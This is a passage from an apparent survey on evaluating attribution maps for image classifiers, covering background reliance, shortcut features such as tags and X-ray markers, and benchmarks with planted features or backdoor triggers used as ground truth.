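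Dividing by the sum of the two drops doesn't solve the problem. The ratio is 0/0 when either part alone is enough. When the model needs both parts, the ratio is 0.5, which matches the Shapley value only because the example is symmetric. If the object alone scored 0.4, the ratio would be 1/1.6, or about 0.63, while the Shapley value would be 0.7.

A better use of the edits is to compute a second ratio, the fraction of the score that the object keeps by itself:

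$$K=\frac{v_O}{v_{OB}}$$

$L$ is the object's contribution when it is added last, and $K$ is its contribution when it is added first. With two parts, the Shapley value is their average, $\rho=\tfrac12(L+K)$. For the models that use only one part, $L$ and $K$ are equal. When either part suffices, $L$ is 0 and $K$ is 1, and when the model needs both, $L$ is 1 and $K$ is 0. A large gap between $L$ and $K$ therefore means that $\rho$ depends on how the evaluator chooses to divide the credit.

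The ratios also depend on the scale of the score. Suppose a two-class model gives the right class a probability of 0.999 for the full image and 0.99 for the object alone. Removing the background lowers the probability by less than 1%, but it lowers the log-odds, the scale on which the network adds up its evidence, by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Log-odds or raw class scores are safer because probabilities close to 1 change little even when the evidence changes a lot.

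### The objection that edited images are unnatural

Models are usually not trained on photographs with grey rectangles or cut-out animals. Arras and colleagues object that a model's predictions on such images may be unreliable, so the score could drop because the picture is unusual rather than because evidence was removed.

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) shows how large this effect can be. Xiao and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, cut out the main objects with a segmentation algorithm, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 82.3% when the new background came from another image of the same class, and 76.3% when it came from a random class. Of the 19.9 points lost between the original photographs and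 the random-class backgrounds, 13.9 are lost even when the background still suggests the right class. Xiao and colleagues therefore count only the remaining 6.0 points as reliance on the background's class signal.

This may undercount, because a bird's own background could fit it better than a random bird background. Still, the comparison is sound because both sets of images contain the same kind of cutting and pasting. The general remedy is a control edit that leaves similar traces but does not change the evidence being tested.

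Other remedies make the edited image more natural. Noise and blurring are gentler than removal because they leave the content partly visible. But Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, warn that such simple edits often work poorly on modern large image models, possibly because these models can still recognise a blurred object. If so, a small drop would be weak evidence about whether they use it.

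Inpainting software fills the space left by a removed object with plausible scenery, but it has its own learned associations. Xiao and colleagues avoided it because it might fill a gap on a flower with an insect, restoring the class they wanted to remove. They covered objects with strips of the surrounding background instead. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) used inpainting, but a person chose the region to remove, repeated the step when necessary and rejected poor results. Automatic inpainting had often left parts of the object or produced implausible structures.

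Natural replacement backgrounds avoid the hole if they cover the whole frame. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a careful version of this method for a dataset of four dog breeds in six environments. The dog keeps its original pixels, position and pose, and the new environment comes from a pool chosen without regard to breed. A detection program searches each background for "dog" and "animal" to exclude any trace of another dog, and a soft mask prevents a hard edge around the cut-out. The same image pairs are used for every network, which makes comparisons between networks fairer.

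The CounterAnimals dataset uses unedited photographs to compare animals in common and uncommon settings, but *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that background reliance alone cannot explain the accuracy gaps reported for it. Photographs from different settings can also differ in lighting, pose or the size of the animal.

The experimenter can also remove the object from every training image, train a new model on the edited images so that they are familiar to it, and measure its accuracy. Arras and colleagues object that this tests a different model from the one under study, and results from Xiao and colleagues support the objection. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40% to 50% of test images correctly, where guessing would give 11%. Networks trained on all of ImageNet scored only 12% to 21% on images with the object tiled over. Retraining measured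 how much a network could learn from the backgrounds, which was far more than the ImageNet-trained networks used.

### How much classifiers rely on the background

Xiao and colleagues found that the accuracy of ImageNet-trained networks fell by 6 to 14 points when objects were placed on random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from the same class. Accuracy fell by 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine broad classes. For one such network, they also checked whether it correctly classified each test image in full, with the object on a random background, and with the background alone. For about 35% of images, the network was correct only when the original background was present. Some of the failures without it must come from the cutting and pasting, so 35% probably overestimates how often the network needed the background.

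For 87.5% of the objects, they could find at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. This worst-case result shows that a background can outweigh the object, but not how often an ordinary background does.

Studies from the following two years measured reliance with noise. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected object outlines for about 26,000 images in ten classes and added the same level of random noise either to the object or to the background. With $a_{fg}$ as the accuracy under noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ as the accuracy under noise on the background and $\bar a$ as their mean, they defined relative foreground sensitivity as

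$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that mean accuracy, so the RFS lies between −1 and 1. If accuracy is 0.9 with a noisy background and 0.7 with a noisy object, the RFS is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. RFS does not estimate $\rho$, because it has the same problem as the ratio of drops. A model that needs both the object and the background fails equally under either kind of noise and gets an RFS of 0. A model that needs only one of the two, no matter which, may not fail at all, and its RFS is then 0/0, which is undefined.

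All the models in that study classified more than 90% of the clean test images correctly, yet their RFS differed widely. ResNets trained to resist adversarial attacks had the lowest values, well below ordinary ResNets. RFS also varied by class, and several networks were often more sensitive to noise around a ship than on it. The overlap between Grad-CAM maps and the objects was similar across models on average, so it did not reveal these differences.

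In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi applied noise to particular background features of a standard ResNet-50. A small amount of noise on the surrounding keys lowered accuracy for "space bar" by 46.15%. Noise on fingers lowered accuracy for "band aid" by 41.54%, and noise on food lowered it for "plate" by 32.31%.

*Hard ImageNet* covers 15 such classes, including ski, snorkel, seat belt and hockey puck. Moayeri and colleagues selected them because the five most influential features for each class in an adversarially trained network all lay outside the object. When the object was removed, a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet still predicted the missing object's class, out of 1,000 options, more than half the time with each of three removal methods. The rate was several times lower for 20 more ordinary comparison classes. Relative foreground sensitivity was often negative.

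These classes are extreme by design, but their objects are also smaller and further from the centre than usual, which an evaluator can check for in other classes. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that background cues in ImageNet more generally are stronger where objects are small or off-centre. This is a problem for localisation metrics because images with small objects are the hardest to score well on by chance, and the model is also more likely to be using something other than the object in them.

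How much the background helps also depends on the classes. Scenery can indicate that someone is skiing, but it gives little evidence of a dog's breed. In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024), a supervised classifier based on CLIP-B, a vision transformer pretrained on captioned images, reached 81.33% accuracy on a version of Hard ImageNet using only the background, 5.2 points below its baseline. On a dog-breed dataset, the background-only accuracy was 5.10%, more than 45 points below the baseline.

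### Measurements on newer models

Bersch and colleagues tested 35 pre-trained models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. Placing objects on black, white or noise backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. On backgrounds with the object removed, six representative models still predicted the missing object's class in 13.3% of cases on average. The best of the 35 models included it in their top five predictions about 40% of the time.

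As a rough estimate from these figures, if a model's accuracy on the original images were 80%, a loss of 14 points would leave 66% on the objects alone, so $K$ would be about 0.83. With a background-only accuracy of 13.3%, $L$ would also be about 0.83. But these are ratios of accuracies over many images, not of scores for one image. The same values could arise if the model drew 83% of its evidence from the object in every image, or if it used only the object in most images and only the background in the rest. An evaluator needs to know which is the case to score maps.

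Bersch and colleagues also placed objects in increasingly foreign scenes. They measured how foreign a scene was by the distance ten trained classifiers put between the object's class and the class that originally belonged there. Over 953,862 composite images, accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the most similar to the most foreign scenes, and it fell for all 35 models. The average drop was 14.46 points, or 9.93 after controlling for placement, size and the difficulty of each background and cut-out. In a separate check, visible edges around the pasted objects explained almost none of the trend. The general strangeness of edited pictures can't explain it either, because every composite contains the same kind of editing.

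Nature scenes mostly lowered accuracy for foreign objects, but some scenes with people or buildings raised it as the mismatch grew. An average over backgrounds can therefore hide opposite effects.

In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, Bersch and colleagues found images where many patches inside the network indicated the correct object but the final prediction was wrong. The correct class was among the top five predictions in 98.7% of these cases. Finding information about the object in the inner layers therefore does not prove that the model used it to make its final prediction.

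Models that answer questions about pictures show similar dependencies. *SpurLens* (2025) used GPT-4 to propose 32 background cues for each of 100 ImageNet classes, and compared how often a model recognised the object with and without each cue. For the great white shark, the largest gap was 18.7 points for Llama 3.2 and 14.0 points for GPT-4o-mini, both with other fish as the cue, and 7.3 points for Qwen2-VL, with a boat as the cue. For the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, the largest gaps ranged from 0 to 6.7 points.

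Choosing the largest of many noisy gaps overstates the typical effect, and photographs with and without a cue can differ in other ways. Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024 and are well behind current models. Still, the results show that these models relied on backgrounds even after training on language and very large image collections.

### Tags, markers and image sharpness

The best-known shortcut in this literature is a photographer's tag in the PASCAL VOC photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that a classifier trained on these photographs relied on the tag to recognise horses. According to Hinns and Martens, about 20% of the horse images in the training set carried it.

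A shortcut in a fifth of the images is easy to miss in an average score. Suppose the classifier relies entirely on the tag in images that have one and entirely on the horse in the rest. The mean inside share is then 0.8, so perfect maps would have a mean mass accuracy of 0.8, which looks respectable. But the individual scores would be 0 for the tagged images and 1 for the others. Removing the horse from each image would separate the two groups.

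In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained convolutional networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the approach of several published detectors. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from one American hospital. The networks could therefore use any systematic difference between the sources, instead of signs of the disease, to tell the two groups apart. On X-rays from other hospitals, they lost half their predictive performance.

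Attribution maps of these networks often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. To test whether the networks used these markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between positive and negative images. Markers from positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and markers from negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so pasting alone is unlikely to explain the change. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds.

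A test at a new hospital can miss such shortcuts if they exist there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and that differences in how patients were positioned also carried over. Good performance on outside data is therefore weaker evidence of what a model uses than the result of editing a particular feature.

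Some shortcuts have no location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative X-rays of COVIDx, a public dataset. Three collections curated by medical professionals showed no such differences. No box can contain the sharpness of a whole image, and each half of a cut-up X-ray would still carry the signal. Removing the lungs would leave the score high, but an evaluator who then searched the background for a decisive object would not find one. The useful edit is to sharpen or soften the entire image.

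### Why a confident prediction is not enough

A common safeguard is to compute localisation scores only for images that the model classifies correctly, or correctly and with high confidence. This excludes images where the model predicts another class, which makes a map for the labelled class hard to interpret, but it doesn't ensure that the model used the object. All four models in the table above give the full image the same score, so no threshold on that score can separate them.

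The filter can even increase the share of images on which the model uses the shortcut. Suppose the same classifier, which relies on the tag whenever it is present, is tested on 100 horse photographs, 20 of them tagged. All the tagged images pass the confidence threshold, because the tag is a very reliable sign of a horse, but only half of the others do. The filter then keeps 20 tagged and 40 untagged images. The share of tagged images rises from a fifth to a third, and the mean mass accuracy of perfect maps falls from 0.80 to 0.67. Such a filter removes shortcut images only if the shortcut produces less confident predictions than the object does, and there is no reason to expect that on test images from the same source as the training data.

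*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tests this with Spurious ImageNet, a collection of unedited photographs that show a misleading feature of a class without the object itself. A classifier that ignores the feature should give these photographs a much lower probability for the class than it gives images of the object. All the tested models trained only on the standard ImageNet collection were heavily influenced by such features. A model can be confident because the object's usual surroundings are present, even when the object is absent.

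### Choosing images for a localisation score

The following procedure selects images by how the model's output changes when they are edited. The evaluator should complete it before computing any attribution map, so that the maps cannot influence the selection.

1. Apply the model's own resizing and cropping to the image and the object mask. Moayeri and colleagues found that the standard ImageNet crop sometimes removes a Hard ImageNet object completely. Discard images where much of the object is missing.
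2. Create the edited versions. Remove the object from its own background, and paste it onto several backgrounds chosen without regard to its class. Check that no other example of the class remains in any background.
3. Paste the object back onto its own filled-in background as a control. If this alone changes the class score by more than, say, 10%, the effects of editing are too large to interpret the other results.
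4. Measure the class score before its conversion to a probability, and subtract the average score of the replacement backgrounds without the object. This makes an image with neither part score 0, as in the table.
5. Compute $L$ from the original background alone and $K$ from the object on the replacement backgrounds. Keep the image if both are at least 0.9 and the result holds for different backgrounds and ways of filling the hole. Values well above 1 indicate that the background counts against the class, which a non-negative inside share can't represent, so those images should go too.

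Suppose the full image scores 8, the object alone scores 7.6 and the background alone scores 0.4. Both $L$ and $K$ are 0.95, so the image is kept. If the background alone scored 5, $K$ would still be 0.95 but $L$ would be 0.375. The object would be sufficient but largely replaceable, so the image would be excluded. The prediction may be correct and confident in both cases.

The limit of 0.9 is a choice, and a stricter one leaves fewer images. Evaluators should therefore publish the limit and the number of images kept for each class along with the localisation score. If most images of skis fail and most images of zebras pass, the score mainly reflects maps of zebras. It also does not measure how the attribution methods perform on the rejected images, where the model may be relying on a shortcut.

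## How do maps score when the model was trained to use known evidence?

An evaluator who trains the model can decide in advance which evidence it will use. The training images contain several features, but only the chosen ones predict the label. After training, the evaluator checks on new images that the prediction changes when a chosen feature changes and stays the same when any other feature changes. The evaluator then compares the attribution maps with the chosen features instead of the object a person would expect.

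When the expected region consists of the chosen features, the inside share $\rho$ is close to 1, so a low mass accuracy shows that the map is wrong. Checking the model is also cleaner than with cut-up photographs, because the training data include images with and without each feature.

### Letters and boxes

Kim and colleagues built the benchmark SMERF (Simulated ModEl Reasoning Evaluation Framework) as a stylised version of their baseball bat example. A letter stands for the bat, and two boxes stand for the hitter and the glove. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels, with a black background and up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a 10 by 10 box called Box 1 and a 4 by 4 box called Box 2. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which makes twelve combinations that Kim and colleagues call buckets.

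A rule assigns each bucket the label 0 or 1, and a convolutional network learns from the images and labels alone. The letter counts as the true feature and the boxes as spurious ones. Depending on the rule, the network has to rely fully on the boxes (full reliance, FR), not at all on them (no reliance, NR), or on one kind of object under a condition set by another (conditional reliance, CR).

| Setting | Rule for the label | Buckets with a label |
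|---|---|---|
| Simple-FR | 1 if Box 1 is present, otherwise 0 | 12 |
| Simple-NR | 1 for B, 0 for A | 8 |
| Complex-FR | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 | 12 |
| Complex-CR1 | With Box 2: 1 if Box 1 is present, otherwise 0. Without Box 2: 1 for B, 0 for A | 10 |
| Complex-CR2 | With Box 1: 1 if Box 2 is present, otherwise 0. Without Box 1: 1 for B, 0 for A | 10 |
| Complex-CR3 | With Box 2: 1 for B, 0 for A. Without Box 2: 1 if Box 1 is present, otherwise 0 | 10 |
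| Complex-CR4 | With Box 1: 1 for B, 0 for A. Without Box 1: 1 if Box 2 is present, otherwise 0 | 10 |

Accuracy in each bucket also helps check whether the network uses the intended evidence. In Simple-FR, six pairs of buckets differ only in whether Box 1 is present. A network that is right in all twelve buckets therefore changes its prediction whenever Box 1 appears, and never because of the letter or Box 2. Accuracy was 100% in every bucket of the two simple settings. In the complex settings it was mostly above 95%, but it fell to 90% for images with a B and both boxes in Complex-CR3, so it is less certain that the network used the intended evidence on those images.

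Kim and colleagues score each map twice. Let $R^+$ be the pixels of the objects that decide the label in that bucket, and $R^-$ the pixels of the other objects. The primary and secondary attribution focus levels are

$$\mathrm{PAFL}=\frac{\sum_{p\in R^+}M_p}{\sum_p M_p},\qquad \mathrm{SAFL}=\frac{\sum_{p\in R^-}M_p}{\sum_p M_p}$$

PAFL and SAFL are both mass accuracies, PAFL for the relevant objects and SAFL for the irrelevant ones. The rest of the attribution lies on the background. A method succeeds in a bucket if its PAFL is above 0.5 and fails if its SAFL exceeds its PAFL. A method that puts 0.3 of its attribution on the relevant objects, 0.1 on the irrelevant ones and 0.6 on the background neither succeeds nor fails.

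The limit of 0.5 is far above chance. Box 1 covers 100 of 4,096 pixels, so a uniform map has a PAFL of 0.024 when only Box 1 matters. Its PAFL is 0.004 when only Box 2 matters.

### Simple rules and complex rules

Kim and colleagues tested ten leading methods, some in several variants. In the simple settings, most had an average PAFL above 0.5 and a lower SAFL. The exceptions were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, an older method that also passes signals backwards through the network.

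Averages hide failures in single buckets. Only one variant of DeepLIFT succeeded in every bucket of both simple settings that contained relevant and irrelevant objects. DeepLIFT traces how the output differs from the output for a reference image. The methods also shifted importance to irrelevant objects when these were present. In Simple-FR, adding a letter lowered the PAFL of all methods, although the network's predictions still depended on Box 1 in exactly the same way. Across buckets, PAFL fell and SAFL rose as the number of objects in the image increased.

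IoU doesn't show this trend. Kim and colleagues computed it by keeping only the highest-scoring pixels, equal in number to the pixels in the relevant object, which discards any weaker importance elsewhere. In one of their examples, a map gives 1 to each pixel of a relevant object, 0.8 to each pixel of an irrelevant one and 0.001 to the background. PAFL is 0.75 and SAFL is 0.24, but the overlap with the irrelevant object is 0 because none of its pixels are among those kept.

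Scores dropped for every method in the complex settings. Integrated Gradients (which adds up the gradients on a path from a reference image to the actual one), DeepLIFT and LRP averaged only just above 0.5. Only one variant of LRP, in Complex-FR, succeeded in every bucket of a complex setting. Maps from Integrated Gradients highlighted almost every object in the image under all seven rules, so a user could not have told from them which rule the network followed.

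In one bucket of Complex-CR2, images contain Box 1 and the letter B but not Box 2. The rule would label these images 0 whatever the letter was, so Kim and colleagues count only Box 1 as relevant. Thirteen of the 15 method variants had their lowest PAFL in this setting on that bucket, and most of them assigned more importance to the letter than to the box.

The letter is arguably not entirely irrelevant there, since it would decide the label if Box 1 were missing, and the Shapley value assigns it some importance for this reason. Suppose an image without any object, which has no label under this rule, scores 0.5 for class 0. The letter B alone scores 0, Box 1 alone scores 1, and the two together score 1. The Shapley value is then +0.75 for the box and −0.25 for the letter. A map that matched these values perfectly would have a PAFL of 0.75 and a SAFL of 0.25 when computed from absolute values,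 which still passes. The choice of definition can justify some importance on the letter, but not more than on the box.

The threshold may be unfair to Grad-CAM. The main networks for complex rules have four layers that each halve the resolution, so the last one has at most 4 by 4 cells, each covering 256 pixels. If Grad-CAM uses that layer, as it normally does, even a map with all its importance in the right cell puts at most 100/256, or 39%, on Box 1, so it cannot pass when Box 1 is the only relevant object. The networks for simple rules have three such layers and finer cells, so the coarser grid could explain part of Grad-CAM's drop from simple to complex rules.

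The two kinds of rule used different networks, which could affect the other methods too. But Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with the larger networks AlexNet and VGG16, and the IoU of all methods fell again as the rules became more complex. Training the networks to resist adversarial attacks improved gradient and SmoothGrad maps under simple rules, but the drop remained.

### The same map with the wrong region

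SMERF can also illustrate what happens when an evaluator picks the wrong region. The network from Simple-FR depends only on Box 1, but an evaluator might believe that it reads letters. For an image with a letter B and both boxes, the table scores three invented maps by mass accuracy, first with Box 1 as the expected region and then with the letter.

| Map | Importance on Box 1, letter, Box 2 | Box 1 expected | Letter expected |
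|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All objects | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Letter only | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The correct map gets zero when the letter is the expected region, and the ranking of the maps is reversed.

High accuracy would not reveal the mistake if every B in the test images came with Box 1 and no A did.

The images of A in that test set get the label 0 because Box 1 is absent, and an absent box has no pixels to mark. Kim and colleagues list no relevant object for such buckets, so PAFL is undefined there. But most attribution methods still return a map, and software that scales the map's values will display bright spots somewhere.

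### Objects pasted onto scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, which predates SMERF, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted cut-out objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, at random places in photographs of scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object class appears in every scene class, with 1,000 images for each pair. They trained two ResNet-50 classifiers on the same images, one with the object as the label and one with the scene.

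| Test images | Accuracy of object classifier | Accuracy of scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Each classifier's accuracy stays the same or rises slightly without the part of the image that its label ignores, and falls to chance (10% with ten classes) or below without the part that its label names. On the same image, the object's outline is therefore the right region for the object classifier but the wrong one for the scene classifier, so a perfect map should have a mass accuracy near 1 for the first and near 0 for the second.

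Yang and Kim scale each map to values between 0 and 1 and average the values over the object's pixels, rather than measuring mass accuracy. They then subtract the scene classifier's average from the object classifier's to get a model contrast score, which is high only if a method's maps change with the model. Suppose one method's averages are 0.60 for the object classifier and 0.55 for the scene classifier, and another's are 0.40 and 0.10. The first method would score higher in a test on the object classifier alone, but its contrast score is 0.05 and the second method's is 0.30.

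Among the pixel maps, Grad-CAM had the highest contrast score. Guided backpropagation highlighted a dog's edges much the same way whether or not the model used the dog.

Yang and Kim's second measure uses only the scene classifier. It counts how often a map gives a region less importance with the object pasted there than without it. The object matters less to the classifier than the scenery it covers, since removing it raised the classifier's confidence on 86.7% of correctly classified images. Random regions would score about 50%. Grad-CAM and plain gradients scored best.

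The third measure uses a dog-like pattern, computed for each image, that leaves the network's output almost unchanged. Adding the pattern made every method except Grad-CAM and plain gradients give that region much more importance on over 80% of images. But plain gradients had a low contrast score, so none of these measures is enough on its own to determine which method is best.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) also trained models to depend on backgrounds, and used SSIM, which compares the local structure of two images, to compare the maps with two reference masks. The first mask represents the spurious background. The second weights the first by the map that the method gives for the background without the object. The second mask allows for a model that uses only part of the background, but it depends on the method under test. If a method always marks the same irrelevant branch,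 the second mask also marks that branch, so the error counts as agreement.

People in the study also saw each model's maps and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model. Their ratings varied widely for the models that relied on the background. The paper concludes that a method's ability to reveal a shortcut may not lead to reliable decisions.

### Changing the labels

A planted feature is useless as a reference if the network doesn't learn it. A network that can already recognise the classes from the original image has little reason to use a new feature, even one that predicts the label perfectly. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) solves this by making the original features less useful. In a task with two classes, it keeps each image's label with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise. It then makes a local change to the image that depends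 on the new label. Without using that change, a classifier can be right on at most

$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

of the images, apart from luck on a finite test set.

With $r$ = 0.5, the original content carries no information about the new label, and $p^*$ is 0.5. Suppose the altered images are exactly the half with new label 1, and the classifier is right on 95% of all images. Undoing the change everywhere lowers accuracy to at most 50%, so at least 45% of all predictions must flip. Only predictions on altered images can flip, so at least 90% of those predictions depend on the change. With $r$ = 0.8, the same initial accuracy would guarantee a loss of only 15 points, because the original content alone could account for 80 points.

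Unlike SMERF, this design gives a guarantee without training on every combination of features. But its main case has a single planted feature, and Kim and colleagues present their combinations of objects as a complement to it.

### Triggers and markers

Backdoor attacks, studied in security research, are another source of known evidence. An attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained network then works normally on clean images but predicts the target class whenever the trigger appears. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses such networks to supply the missing ground truth, since the trigger clearly causes the changed prediction.

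The evaluator can check that the model relies on the trigger by adding it to each image and seeing whether the predicted class changes. The evaluator can then test the map on the same photograph with and without the trigger, since a faithful map for the target class should move to the trigger when it appears. This works when the trigger is a visible patch, but other attacks blend a faint pattern into the whole image or warp it slightly, which leaves no small region that a map could hit or miss.

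Triggers are usually small, and some measures rank maps poorly when they are. Suppose a trigger covers 2% of the image and the score is the average absolute difference between the map and a mask that is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. A blank map has an error of 0.02. A map that gives 1 to the trigger and 0.03 to every other pixel has an error of about 0.029. It scores worse than the blank map even though its mass accuracy is 0.40, twenty times the chance level.

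A simple exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a classifier on images with a 5 by 5 marker in one corner, then scores the attribution maps with the pointing game, using the marker as the target. The classifier is right on 98.0% of test images with the marker and 63.0% of those without it. On marked images, the highest-valued pixel falls in the marker region for 96% of gradient maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps.

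On clean images, where the corner is empty, the highest-valued pixel still falls there in 56% of gradient maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps. The textbook treats this as a sign that the model still relies on the corner. This result is a hit or an error depending on how importance is defined. A sensitivity map should mark the corner because a change there would alter the prediction, but the empty corner has no marker that could contribute to the class score.

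In a similar case, Bacha and George (2025) found that Grad-CAM behaved differently. For *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, they trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the sheep images. The network often mistook sheep for cows when the square was missing. On one misclassified sheep image without the square, Grad-CAM marked mainly the sheep. That map would score well against the sheep's outline, even though the missing square caused the mistake. A single image can't show how often this happens.

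### Varying how often the shortcut occurs

Experiments with a planted feature usually test the extremes, where the model depends on the feature completely or not at all. Several studies instead vary how predictive the feature is in small steps, train a network at each step, and check whether the importance attributed to the feature changes with the network's reliance on it.

Yang and Kim trained networks to classify ten types of scene, varying the number of classes, from one to ten, in which every image had a dog pasted onto it. Bamboo forest was always one of these classes, so the dog identified it when no other class had one and gave no information when all ten did. Removing the dog from the bamboo forest images lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points when one to six classes had dogs, and by 2 points or less when seven or more did. Grad-CAM's contrast scores followed this pattern closely, while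 those of the other pixel methods changed much less. Because reliance on the dog fell in one step, the experiment mostly tests whether a method can distinguish networks that rely on the dog from those that rely on it little or not at all, rather than whether it detects small differences in reliance.

Hinns and Martens varied the share of zebra training images that had a watermark in a random corner, while images of horses, the other class, never had one. They divided each image into named parts, such as eyes and hooves, and ranked the parts by their average importance in LRP maps. The watermark stood out once about 15% of the zebra images had it. The gap in accuracy between watermarked and clean images hardly changed until the share passed 25%. Beyond that point the gap grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points, but the watermark's average rank moved only from about 2.3 to 1.5.

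The maps therefore indicated reliance on the watermark before accuracy did, but their scores barely changed during the largest increase in reliance. A rank has to level off as it approaches 1, so the average importance itself might have kept growing. The early signal is also harder to confirm than the late one, because accuracy doesn't change if the watermark adds a little to a class score that was already high enough. Measuring how much the class score changes when the watermark is added would show whether the networks at 15% were already using it.

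Bacha and George measured importance in the training images instead. They added a coloured patch to some of the dog images in a small three-class dataset, varying the share with the patch from 0% to 100% in 17 steps, and tested each network on ships with the same patch. As the patch became more common, the networks misclassified more of these ships. For each misclassified test image, they found the training images that had contributed most to the error and mapped which of their pixels were responsible. The share of the top pixels that lay in the patch also rose as the patch became more common. At each step they used only five test images, with ten training images for each, so the curve is rough.

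The reverse question is whether the real features lose importance when the model learns to use something else. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) added a block of colour, different for each class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images in steps of 10 percentage points. At each step they averaged the importance of a fixed list of real concepts, such as "smiling" for faces. This average should fall as the network relies more on the blocks. They compared it with the accuracy on clean images minus the accuracy on images with blocks. This difference becomes more negative as reliance on the blocks grows, so a good method should show a positive correlation between the two.

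The paper's own method, which hides a concept in the image and records the change in the output, had correlations of 0.85 on celebrity faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. The established method TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a direction in its inner layers that represents a concept, had correlations of 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant. PCBM, which trains a simpler model to imitate the network, had correlations from −0.84 to 0.71, depending on the version and the dataset. These scores are for concepts, not pixel maps, and an average over all the concepts can't show whether any single one has the right importance. But the results show that a method can keep assigning importance to real features after the network has switched to a shortcut.

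### Do planted cues stand for natural ones?

The main objection to these tests is that white boxes and coloured squares are not much like the cues in real photographs. A method might fail the tests and still explain an ordinary classifier well, or pass them and explain it badly.

Kim and colleagues replaced SMERF's black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Scores fell overall, and complex rules again gave lower scores than simple ones. Even with simple rules, every method scored far below 0.5 in its worst bucket. They conclude that SMERF gives a rough upper limit on how well a method will do in more realistic conditions. Yang and Kim similarly argue that a method that fails an easy test is likely to fail harder ones, but that passing doesn't guarantee it will work on real images.

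The score itself may cause some of the drop on photographs. If a map gives 1 to each pixel of Box 1 and 0.05 to every other pixel, its PAFL is only 0.33, because the small values add up over almost 4,000 pixels. A viewer of this map would still clearly see that Box 1 matters.

A black background also helps some methods more than others. Black pixels have the value 0, so Gradient × Input gives them no importance. Integrated Gradients does the same if the reference image is black. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad can still assign importance to the background. This may be why plain gradients were among the worst methods in SMERF's simple settings but among the best at ignoring Yang and Kim's pasted objects. In Yang and Kim's tests, Integrated Gradients highlighted dog patterns that had little effect on the model's output. A method that does poorly on a toy test can therefore still do well on a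 more realistic one.

Natural shortcuts are also often spread across the image. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training objectives that use explanations to steer networks away from shortcuts, and measured how much the networks' reliance shifted to the foreground. The shift was clearest for patches and for backgrounds that were strongly correlated with the label. It was weaker and less reliable for colour, which covers the whole image and is hard to separate from the object. The study did not measure the accuracy of maps, but its results suggest that findings for a patch may not apply to a tint or a texture.

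The evaluator of a planted test also knows where to look. According to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), explanations have often worked for shortcuts people already suspected but seem to struggle with unexpected ones. A PAFL of 0.6 on a known box is good evidence that the map is mostly right, but a user who had never heard of the box might not pick it out from the other bright spots.

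*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports more favourable results for some methods. It compares the explanations of models that learned a shortcut with those of models that didn't, so it doesn't need a target region. A difference between the two groups shows that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but a user with only one model can't make this comparison.

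## Can a map score well without reflecting the model?

A map can also score well without containing any information about the model. The object in a photograph is often the most central and most sharply outlined thing in it, so a map that marks central or sharply outlined areas will often fall on the object. Even if the evaluator knows that the model uses only the object, a low score proves that the map is wrong, but a high score could still come from the photograph alone.

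### Centred objects, strong edges and fixed patterns

Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle of the frame. Suppose objects cover 20% of the image on average, but cover the centre pixel in 60% of images. A map with a single bright dot in the centre then scores 0.60 in the pointing game, while a map with the dot at a random pixel scores about 0.20.

Objects also tend to have sharper outlines and more texture than the sky, grass or wall behind them. An edge filter finds these outlines and textures from the pixel values alone. The discrete Laplace filter, for example, adds the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The result is zero on an even surface and far from zero at an edge.

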